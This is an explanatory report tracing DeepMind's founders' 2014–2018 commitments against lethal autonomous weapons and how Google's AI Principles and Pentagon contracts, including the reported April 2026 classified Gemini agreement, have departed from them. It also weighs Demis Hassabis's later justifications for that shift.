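# DeepMind, its founders and the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

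## What DeepMind and its founders signed

On 18 July 2018 DeepMind and its three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, a public promise to have nothing to do with weapons that choose and kill people on their own. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the pledge. Hassabis was then DeepMind's chief executive, Legg its chief scientist and Suleyman its head of applied AI. They had founded the artificial intelligence company in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Suleyman left Google in 2022. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI laboratories, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models.

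Google dropped its published ban on weapons in February 2025 and, according to press reports, agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Whether DeepMind and its founders have kept their word depends first on what they promised. There were several commitments between 2014 and 2018, and they differ in what they cover and whom they bind.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

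Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, FLI's press release for the pledge's launch, described lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person with no human "in-the-loop". A human is in the loop when a person must authorise each use of force before it happens.

Conn excluded the drones of 2018 from the definition because people controlled them. Conn also excluded autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, reasoning that "lethal" implies killing a human being.

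The first exclusion depends on who decides, however much of the work software does beforehand. If a program sifts surveillance video, ranks the people in it and recommends a strike, and an officer approves, the system is not a lethal autonomous weapon by Conn's definition, even if the officer took only four seconds. The second exclusion is less clear about a system that hunts tanks without human approval, because it attacks a machine but will probably kill the crew. The phrase "merely defend" suggests that Conn did not mean to exclude such a system from the definition, though the release contains nothing more on the point.

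### The 2014 condition

Google made the earliest commitment when it bought DeepMind in January 2014. The technology news site The Information reported at the time that the deal came with an ethics board for AI. Hassabis confirmed this a year later in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, and added that a separate term of the sale (the "2014 condition") ruled out military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.

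Neither company has published the clause, so outsiders know it only through accounts like this one. They cannot tell how long it was meant to last, whether it covered technology that DeepMind would develop jointly with other parts of Google, or who could waive it. Google also never published a list of the ethics board's members.

As Hassabis described it, the 2014 condition was much broader than anything the founders later signed. A ban on military use covers a program that schedules army supply trucks as well as one that guides a missile. Unlike the later documents, the condition also bound the buyer.

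### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

The founders' first public statement on the subject was the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, which AI and robotics researchers released on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Its argument is mostly about an arms race. The researchers thought autonomous weapons were years away, not decades. They argued that because such weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no costly or rare raw materials, other powers would follow if one major power pushed ahead, and cheap mass-produced copies would in time reach the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords. They acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the side that owns them, but said it also makes going to war easier. They also wrote that most AI researchers had no wish to build weapons and feared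 that the few who did would provoke a public backlash against the whole field.

They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". In one respect this is stricter than the definition FLI gave three years later. An officer who approves a machine's choices without looking at them is formally in the loop, but it would be hard to call that meaningful control. The letter's exemption is also narrower. It covers cruise missiles, and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions", so a drone whose software proposes targets may not be exempt.

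Hassabis and Suleyman both signed the 2015 letter. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of campaign groups, circulated a copy that listed Hassabis among the notable signatories. Suleyman is on FLI's longer selection of signatories, which the environmental magazine Ecohustler reproduces in *Slaughterbots*. ITPro's *Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts write to the UN* later called him a veteran of the 2015 letter. Legg is not in FLI's selection, but it shows only a few dozen of the more than 22,000 people who had signed by then, so his absence is weak evidence that he didn't sign.

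Two years later Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, organised a second letter, signed by founders and heads of AI and robotics companies. He addressed it to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which states restrict particular kinds of arms. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the signatories say that others might turn their products into weapons. They welcome the convention's new group of government experts and offer it technical advice, but regret that its first meeting, due on 21 August 2017, was cancelled because a few states had not paid their dues. They implore the treaty's members to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

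The 2017 letter does not contain the word "ban", but FLI presented it as a demand for one. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) said that the signatories were calling on the UN to ban autonomous weapons. *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (Morris, 2017) noted on the day of publication that the letter was "more circumspect" than the accompanying press release. This difference in wording matters little for DeepMind's founders, since the two who signed in 2017 had both asked for a ban in 2015.

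Those two were again Suleyman and Hassabis, although copies of *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) differ. The copy in the Dutch government's archive of official publications, apparently the launch version, lists only Suleyman. Stop Killer Robots' copy lists Suleyman twice, once beside Hassabis and once alone, which looks like the result of a late addition. FLI's copy lists the two together, and its press release of 20 August already named both. Legg is not on any of the three lists.

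Both letters are requests to governments and do not commit their signatories to anything in their own work. An executive could have signed both and then sold targeting software without breaking a promise, though critics could have called that hypocrisy.

### The 2018 pledge, clause by clause

The pledge came a few weeks after Google promised that its AI would not go into weapons. Google made that promise under pressure from staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, as MIT Technology Review recalled in its report on the signing. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, announced the pledge in Stockholm, at the same annual conference where the researchers had released the 2015 letter.

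The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* is only a few paragraphs long. It begins with the concession that AI will play a growing part in military systems and that people need to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The signatories therefore accept some military uses of AI, which the 2014 condition, as Hassabis described it, did not.

The signatories then argue on moral grounds that the choice to kill someone "should never be delegated to a machine", because machines would then be making decisions "for which others – or nobody – will be culpable". Nobody can meaningfully blame or punish a machine. If it kills the wrong person, the blame falls either on someone who did not make that choice, such as the commander or the programmer, or on nobody. One could reply that a commander who launches such a weapon is responsible for whatever it does, much as an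 officer who lays a minefield is responsible for the mines. The word "others" partly answers this, because it covers cases where a person takes the blame for a decision the machine made. The argument applies however accurately the weapon picks its targets, which is presumably why the pledge uses the word "never".

The second argument is practical and depends on facts. The signatories say lethal autonomous weapons would be "dangerously destabilizing for every country and individual". Such weapons remove the risk and difficulty of killing and make it hard to trace who did it, which would suit a government that wanted to oppress its own people, especially if it linked the weapons to surveillance and data systems. The signatories add that these weapons differ from nuclear, chemical and biological ones, and that a single group acting alone could too easily start an arms race that the world lacks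 the technical tools and institutions to manage. Better methods of tracing attacks would weaken this argument. But the argument makes no exception for groups that work for a signatory's own government.

The signatories then call on governments for "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against the weapons. Because these are currently absent, they promise to hold themselves to "a high standard" by neither participating in nor supporting the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

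News reports tended to describe the pledge more narrowly than it was written. Fortune (2018) described a pledge never to help design killer robots, and MIT Technology Review a guarantee not to develop them. The pledge also covers trade and use, and the word "support" extends it to those who build nothing themselves. It is unclear how far this extends, because the pledge sets no limit on how indirect the support can be. A company that sells cloud computing to an army, for example, supports in some sense whatever the army runs on it. The pledge also omits the word "knowingly", which would have settled many of the hard cases in the signatories' favour.

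### What kind of promise it is

Tegmark said he was excited to see AI leaders "shifting from talk to action", which is fair compared with the two letters, because the signatories were now binding themselves. But the pledge is thin. It has no annex of definitions, only a passing description of weapons "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Conn's definition and its two exclusions are in the press release.

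The pledge's wording does not quite match Conn's definition. It does not require the targets to be human, so on its own it might cover the anti-missile gun that Conn excluded. But it may be more lenient about a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself while an operator watches, ready to stop it. A signatory could argue that human intervention remains possible, but Conn's definition would cover that weapon because the operator only watches and does not authorise the attack.

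The pledge also has no monitoring body, reporting duty or penalty. Signatories join through a web form, and only their reputation holds them to their word afterwards. The pledge has no exit procedure either. Arms treaties usually let a state withdraw after giving notice, so that everyone knows who is still bound. A signatory who no longer agrees with the pledge can only say so publicly, and if they stay silent, others have no reason to think the promise is over.

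### Who signed

At the launch, Conn counted more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries, and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. The list of organisations has since grown to about 260, including a few duplicates. It includes universities, robotics start-ups, national AI societies, peace campaigns, a transhumanist party and the Sisters of St. Francis. Google DeepMind is listed first and is the only one of today's leading AI developers on the list, which does not include OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. Elon Musk signed as an individual, but SpaceX and Tesla did not sign.

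"Google DeepMind" in that entry means the London company of 2018, which already used the name, including in FLI's press release from the day of the launch. Google gave the same name to a much larger unit it formed in 2023, and the pledge has no rule about successors. The new unit contains the old company, Hassabis ran both, and the entry is still on the list, though a strict reader could say that the new unit never signed anything.

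The three founders head the list of individuals, each as co-founder of DeepMind, and Defense One (2018) singled them out in its report. The pledge is the only document in the series that Legg certainly signed. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's research and machine intelligence work, and Jay Yagnik, a vice president at Google AI, are listed a little further down. Dozens of engineers and researchers at Google and DeepMind also signed.

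Google and its parent company, Alphabet, are not among the organisations that signed the pledge. A vice president who signs with his job title commits only himself, and a subsidiary's signature does not ordinarily bind its owner. Google's own restrictions were in a separate document, the AI Principles of June 2018, which Google wrote and could change. The pledge therefore does not restrict what Google sells or to whom, but it does commit DeepMind not to help with any sales of lethal autonomous weapons.

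### The missing law

The signatories said they were binding themselves because there was no law, and more than eight years later there is still none, though support for one has grown. Conn counted 19 states that wanted an outright ban at the end of 2016 and 26 that wanted some form of ban by April 2018; the pledge page gives 30. Around 100 countries backed legally binding rules in November 2026, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. That figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because binding rules are a looser demand than a ban.

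The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, delegates instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, and Russia's procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

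The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement. Tegmark complained that states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them, including those building the weapons, can block a treaty. Some observers and former military officials therefore want governments to consider negotiating outside it, as they did for the 1990s treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

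## Google's defence work since 2018

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so the main limits on what Google sells to armed forces, apart from ordinary law, are ones Google wrote itself. The first, the AI Principles, followed staff protests over Project Maven.

### Project Maven and the 2018 AI Principles

Google supplied open-source object-recognition software, already available to its cloud customers, for Maven's analysis of drone footage. According to 9to5Google, the company said the software would run only on unclassified data and only flag images for people to review. It also promised "non-offensive uses only" in a statement quoted by Global News. Google had no published rule on military work at the time but said it was developing one.

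Many employees found these assurances inadequate. Although a program that flags a truck is not a weapon, the analyst who checks the flag may pass the truck's position to someone choosing targets. In April, Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that the work could improve the targeting of drone strikes and that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter against it. The signers asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". By mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning, according to a Gizmodo report cited by Fortune (2018).

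Google let the contract lapse. It was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The data-analysis company Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, days after confirming that it would not renew its Maven contract, as the Associated Press noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Most of the text sets out seven aims, such as being "socially beneficial". A separate section lists four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy, including weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

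That ban applied to all weapons, whether or not a person pulled the trigger, so it covered more weapons than the pledge DeepMind signed a month later. But its scope depended heavily on the words "principal purpose". Software for steering a missile plainly fell under the ban. Image recognition that mostly sorted footage and occasionally helped to pick a target probably didn't, unless picking a target counted as directly facilitating injury. Google also wrote that it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

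One of the seven aims included a test that later became more important. When judging a potentially harmful use, Google would consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool, fitting tools together for a customer, or building something custom.

### Cloud contracts under the 2018 rules

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit the AI Principles, and that parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications. It also said it would have bid for some of the work if the Pentagon had been willing to use several suppliers, so it was not refusing to sell computing to the armed forces in general.

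In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing, including AI tools, to the Israeli government. Google has said that the contract is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. But Time magazine reported in April 2024 that Israel's defence ministry had its own secure entry point to Google's cloud. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that Google employees had worked to give the Israeli military more access to its AI tools after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Neither report established that Google's tools chose targets. The 2018 ban on weapons was in force throughout, but Google could argue that it did not apply because the principal purpose of rented servers and general-purpose AI tools is not to injure people.

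The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract with a ceiling of $9 billion. In December 2022 it awarded the contract jointly to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for individual orders. This removed the single-supplier condition that Google had complained about in 2018. Google joined the contract without changing the Principles.

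### The merger that made Google DeepMind the builder of Gemini

Until 2023 DeepMind was mainly a research laboratory, and Google could sell a lot of cloud computing without using DeepMind's work. That changed with the April 2023 merger, when Google gave the new unit the job of building Gemini. The first Gemini models came out that December.

Gemini is a general-purpose model that can summarise a maintenance manual or, given intelligence reports, draw up a list of possible targets. Google sells it to businesses and governments through its cloud division, so a defence ministry that buys Gemini is buying Google DeepMind's main product. The merger did not change the AI Principles, and the ban on weapons stayed in them for almost two more years.

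### What Google removed in February 2025

Google replaced the Principles on 4 February 2025. Tiku and De Vynck, in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, used an Internet Archive copy to show that the four exclusions were still online the previous Thursday. A PDF edition of the earlier text, Google's *AI Principles*, includes the line "this list may evolve" under the exclusions, which left Google room to change them. The revised edition of Google's *AI Principles* has no list of exclusions.

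| What Google said it would not pursue | What the revised Principles contain instead |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, except where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | An aim to develop AI where likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to cause or directly facilitate injury to people | Nothing |
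| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Nothing |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | A commitment to oversight and due diligence, to align with international law and human rights |

Google's revised AI principles changed little on overall harm, because the 2018 version also allowed the company to weigh benefits against risks. The revision replaced a prohibition on violating international law with an aim to comply with it. The revised text does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance".

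Google also changed its promise about human control of its AI, from "appropriate human direction and control" in 2018 to "appropriate human oversight" in the revised version. A person who directs a system tells it what to do, while a person who oversees it may only watch and step in when something goes wrong. The new wording could therefore allow a weapon to operate without a human in the loop, as long as someone is monitoring it.

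Hassabis co-wrote the blog post announcing the change, Google's *Responsible AI*, which cited global competition for AI leadership as part of the background. Google would now assess each piece of work by its benefits and risks and stay consistent with international law. It would also consider whether the work needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available general-purpose technology. The 2018 Principles had included the same test of Google's involvement, but alongside a ban on weapons. ConductAtlas, an automated archive of company policies, had recorded no further change to the Principles by late October 2026.

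### Gemini on the Pentagon's unclassified systems

Five months after the revision, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each contract has a ceiling of $200 million, according to the office's announcement, CDAO (2025). The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps by itself instead of answering one question at a time.

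The announcement was vague about what the work was for. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) gave a clearer account, based on more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that the news site The Intercept obtained after suing for them. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The possible applications included logistics, intelligence and "warfighting", and all four agreements provided for a two-way exchange of information. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI in military conflict at Cambridge, told Biddle that under these terms company engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. That is her reading of all the contracts together, and it does not establish that Google built a targeting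 tool. But it is hard to describe a contract to build prototypes as simply the sale of a general-purpose product.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial AI models to more than three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model on it. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined only on 31 August 2026. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified data, and presumably much of its use is for office work.

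Usage grew fast, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. The War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, said in May 2026 that 1.3 million people had used the portal since its launch. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in mid-June. Daily users are unlikely to have exceeded May's cumulative total within about six weeks, so the June figure may also be cumulative.

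### The drone-swarm contest

Google also entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let a commander control a swarm of autonomous drones by voice, turning spoken commands such as "left" into digital instructions. Google's entry was among the successful submissions, but on 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) made this public in late April.

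Google's official reason for dropping out of the Pentagon's drone swarm contest was a lack of "resourcing". According to internal records seen by Bloomberg's reporters, the decision followed an ethics review. A longer version of their story, which the trade site UAS Vision reposted as *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, adds that several of the Google employees involved were disappointed. A spokesperson said that Google had "decided not to pursue a bid" so that it could concentrate on work where its models are most effective, and did not address questions about the review. The phrase "decided not to pursue a bid" is odd, because Google had already entered the contest.

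Both reasons may be true. The records, as Bloomberg described them, show that the review came before the withdrawal, but not that it caused it. Still, an ethics panel could find plenty to object to in the later stages of the contest, which call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and for control of the drones from "launch to termination". The revised Principles did not oblige Google to withdraw, so if it did so for ethical reasons, it made a judgement about this one project. Google publicly gave both an ethical and a practical reason for leaving the JEDI bidding in 2018, but only a practical one for this withdrawal in 2026.

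OpenAI, Palantir and xAI stayed in the contest. Anthropic had also applied, believing that its entry did not cross its own limits on autonomous weapons, but the organisers did not select it.

### The terms of the April 2026 agreement

In March 2026 Google deployed Gemini agents to the Pentagon's workforce on unclassified systems, according to The Next Web. The April 2026 agreement opened classified systems to Gemini as well. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed it at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, while Google researchers were protesting against it. Google confirmed that it had amended its existing contract to give the Pentagon access through an API, an interface through which the Pentagon's own software, including programs Google has never seen, can send requests to Gemini and receive answers.

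The text is not public. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from The Information, which first reported the terms, and from other outlets that repeated them or confirmed some of them.

The Pentagon can reportedly use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". A Pentagon official confirmed that the agreement includes the "lawful use" language, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). How much this wording rules out depends on the law, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported that Congress was then far from passing limits on military AI.

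According to the reported wording, Gemini is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, a term that expressly includes target selection, and "should not be used for" either. The sentence ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". The mention of target selection extends the statement to software that picks targets for a weapon somebody else built. But "should not" is weaker than "must not", and press reports give no definition of "appropriate". It is also unclear whether the condition about human oversight applies to surveillance as well as to weapons. If it does, mass surveillance with appropriate oversight would be acceptable. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that experts saw no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon in this wording.

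Google also reportedly has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". In principle it could still object to an unlawful operation, but only if it knew about the operation. The Next Web reported that Google cannot see the requests or answers on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet.

The last reported term requires Google to help adjust its models' safety settings at the government's request. These settings include training that makes a model refuse some requests, and filters that block certain questions or answers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. This term may matter more than the lack of a veto, because a refusal trained into the model is about the only limit that would work where Google cannot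 see how the model is used.

Google presents the agreement as routine. A spokesperson said that the company supports government agencies in areas like logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance, and that it remained committed to the "consensus" against autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". The spokesperson also told Bloomberg that providing access to existing models stops short of building bespoke ones for the Pentagon. By that reasoning, the classified agreement is consistent with Google's withdrawal from the drone contest, which asked for a purpose-built control system. The Next Web doubted that the distinction means much on a classified network, where the Pentagon can put a general-purpose model to any lawful use, including the ones the contest was for. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that models like Gemini are, for now, too large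 and slow to run on board a drone. That limit does not apply to choosing targets from a data centre. The researcher was more worried about the precedent for later systems.

On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The networks include those for secret and for the most highly classified material, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay, and a spokesperson said some companies were still finalising details.

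### OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's refusal

OpenAI had already accepted a similar "all lawful use" clause, but its other terms appear stricter. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios, while Google agreed to adjust its own. Bullock thought OpenAI also had a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, but he found none in Google's terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. That evidence is incomplete for both companies. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and other clauses could undercut the assurances. The Intercept has since obtained a contract for OpenAI's classified work, but was still waiting for Google's as of September 2026.

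Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" terms. It wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials said they wanted neither, but would not let a supplier have the final say. They designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Google is investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to The Next Web.

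The courts have split over the designation. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Pentagon had started moving its classified AI work to other suppliers before the appeals court ruled. It was about to finish, Vincent (2026) reported on 11 September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

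## How the three founders have explained their position since

Hassabis has done nearly all the explaining. He was running Google DeepMind when Google dropped its ban on weapons, a decision he helped announce, and when it signed the April 2026 agreement. Legg stayed at the company and has said almost nothing about military work. Suleyman went on to Microsoft, which has large defence contracts of its own.

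### The appeal to democracy and security

Hassabis wrote the February 2025 blog post with James Manyika, another senior Google executive. They described AI as becoming as pervasive as mobile phones and noted that the G7 and other bodies had published frameworks for it. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and "supports national security". They didn't mention weapons or explain why Google had dropped its ban on them.

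At a summit in Paris a few days later, Hassabis argued that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*. In an April interview for Time, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him whether he had given up the 2014 condition for the chance to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of a person. Hassabis said he didn't think so. He said the world had become much more dangerous and he no longer thought it clear that democratic values would win. He added that working with governments also helped Google to work with regulated industries such as banking and health care.

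He kept this position as the Pentagon work grew. At a Google DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, he reportedly said he was comfortable with Google's stance and that it made sense to support democratically elected governments. TechSpot, citing Business Insider, adds that Tom Lue, a vice president, told the same meeting that the company was "leaning more" into national security work.

The argument is a serious one. If authoritarian states put AI into their armed forces while the best laboratories in democracies refuse to work with their own militaries, the refusal may leave the authoritarian states with better AI weapons and do little to reduce the total number. Someone could have signed the 2018 pledge in good faith and come to believe this later.

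But the examples Hassabis gives don't require the change he is defending. He told Perrigo that Google arguably had a "moral duty" to help with cyber defence and biosecurity. A company can do both while refusing to help select people to kill. The 2018 Principles expressly allowed military work on cybersecurity, and none of their four exclusions would have stopped Google from helping a government detect a dangerous pathogen.

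Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the April 2026 agreement, makes a version of this reply in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). Turner argues that even someone who thinks democracies need autonomous weapons to survive can still favour limits on what Google supplies. Microsoft set such a limit in September 2025, when it cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud and AI services but kept other Israeli military business. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

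Hassabis could answer that the Pentagon wasn't offering such a compromise. Anthropic asked for two exceptions and lost its place on national security systems, so Google may have had to choose between accepting any lawful use and doing no classified work. That would be a better defence than the one he has given, but he would have to say openly that access to classified work was worth giving up an enforceable limit on autonomous weapons.

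### The argument that everyone has the technology now

Hassabis also thinks that a refusal achieves less than it once did. He told Axios that there were now "tons of models available", Chinese and Western, open and proprietary, and that much of the technology had become a commodity. He mentioned DeepSeek and Llama to Perrigo, two families of models that anyone can download. Once a model is open, he said, the whole world can use it for anything.

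Hassabis distinguishes widely available technology from bespoke work. If an army can download a good general-purpose model, withholding Gemini does little for peace. Bespoke work, however, may give the customer something it couldn't get elsewhere, and he said Google would concentrate that work on fields like cyber defence.

However, Hassabis conceded to Perrigo that the open models were perhaps "not quite as good" as the best proprietary ones, and the Pentagon evidently wants the best ones. He also treats the spread of open models as a danger in its own right. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he asked how anyone could stop "bad actors" from turning general-purpose technology to harmful ends. The two views are compatible, but together they show only that Google would contribute less to any harm than it used to, not that it would contribute nothing. A promise to stay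 out of something also doesn't usually lapse because others are willing to do it.

### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Hassabis's most disputed statement to Perrigo was that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said it had always been fundamental that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He called this a high bar, and said respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

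Hassabis's remarks to Axios suggest the most charitable reading. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said, adding that Google's leaders were the same people as the day before. On this view, a rule is a value applied to particular circumstances, so an honest person may need a new rule to serve the same value when circumstances change. That isn't absurd, though outsiders can't check a claim about Hassabis's values.

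But the statement is false as a description of the published AI Principles. The weapons ban in the 2018 exclusions, which Fortune printed as a numbered list, was separate from the benefit test, so Google would have had to turn down a weapon even if it believed the benefits were enormous. In a shorter essay for Transformer, an AI newsletter, Turner pointed out that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of the new principles and then told an interviewer that nothing about them had changed.

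Turner also denies that the benefit test is a principle. On Turner's account, people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, and a promise to weigh each case leaves every case open. Hassabis would presumably answer that the weighing is strict. He told Axios that Google had the right committees and senior people to think through "tricky tradeoffs". They may well be conscientious, but an outsider can't tell from the test whether Google will build a particular weapon next year.

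The test is also hard to apply to the April 2026 agreement. Google could weigh the contract as a whole before signing, by guessing at the likely uses, but it can't weigh each use afterwards because it reportedly can't see what the Pentagon does with Gemini on classified networks.

Within two days of the revision, Human Rights Watch (2025) had objected to the loss of explicit prohibitions. It complained that Google now promised to "align with" human rights without explaining how, and argued that some uses of AI are too risky. Hassabis is right that human rights are still in the text, but they are now only an aim.

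### His view of autonomous weapons

Hassabis hasn't renounced the opinion behind the 2018 pledge. In February 2025 he reminded Axios that he had publicly opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but added that some countries were building them, which he called "just a reality".

He seems to want a ban but to doubt that restraint by a few will achieve much. In the other interview from Paris, Axios reported his view that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them. "But it has to be international," he said, because otherwise nations will compete. He compared the problem to climate change, where he saw less cooperation than before. Nations have since deadlocked over a weapons treaty, which supports his pessimism.

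It is an awkward reason for relaxing the pledge, which the signatories made because there were no international rules. He may have since decided that a voluntary promise is useless without a treaty, but he hasn't said so.

### A seat at the table instead of a charter

Hassabis now distrusts the kind of binding structure he once wanted for DeepMind. After selling the company, he and the other founders spent years trying to get it a separate legal structure under a partly independent board. Pichai refused, and the talks ended in 2021 without a separation.

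Hassabis explained what he learned from this to Sebastian Mallaby, whose book *The Infinity Machine* is about Hassabis and DeepMind. Turner quotes the passage. The founders had wanted safeguards that were "trustless", meaning they would hold even if DeepMind and Google didn't trust each other. Hassabis came to think this was very hard to achieve. He doubted that a governance board would make the right decision "when it came to the crunch". He also objected to a safety charter because "it's not realistic to create bright‑line principles years in advance", since the people writing them would probably put the lines in the wrong places.

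So Hassabis decided to put the same energy into earning trust, which he called "leaning into Google rather than leaning out". Someone who takes part in decisions can help settle a safety question when it comes up, and colleagues who have succeeded together are more likely to listen to one another. He described the change as growing up, from idealist to realist, "but hopefully still with your values".

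DeepMind's history gives him some support. The ethics board that came with the 2014 sale reportedly met once, in 2015, and then lapsed. The 2018 Principles also fit his complaint about lines in the wrong places, since their "principal purpose" wording is hard to apply to a general-purpose model like Gemini. But Google could have redrawn that line instead of removing it without a replacement. It also isn't obvious that the line in the 2018 pledge, about machines that choose and kill people, has aged badly.

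Turner replies that a trusted insider faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives. An executive has shares in the company, friends there and a self-image tied to it. Turner also points out that Hassabis adopted this philosophy only after Pichai turned down the alternative. That timing is a reason to ask what the philosophy has achieved, though it doesn't make the philosophy wrong.

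Influence from inside has had mixed results at best. The withdrawal from the drone contest is evidence that it works, if the ethics review caused the withdrawal. The April 2026 agreement is strong evidence against it, because the reported restrictions on autonomous weapons don't appear to be enforceable. Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, but outsiders can't tell. This is a weakness of relying on trust, because a private conversation with Pichai leaves nothing to inspect, whereas a board can at least publish its decisions.

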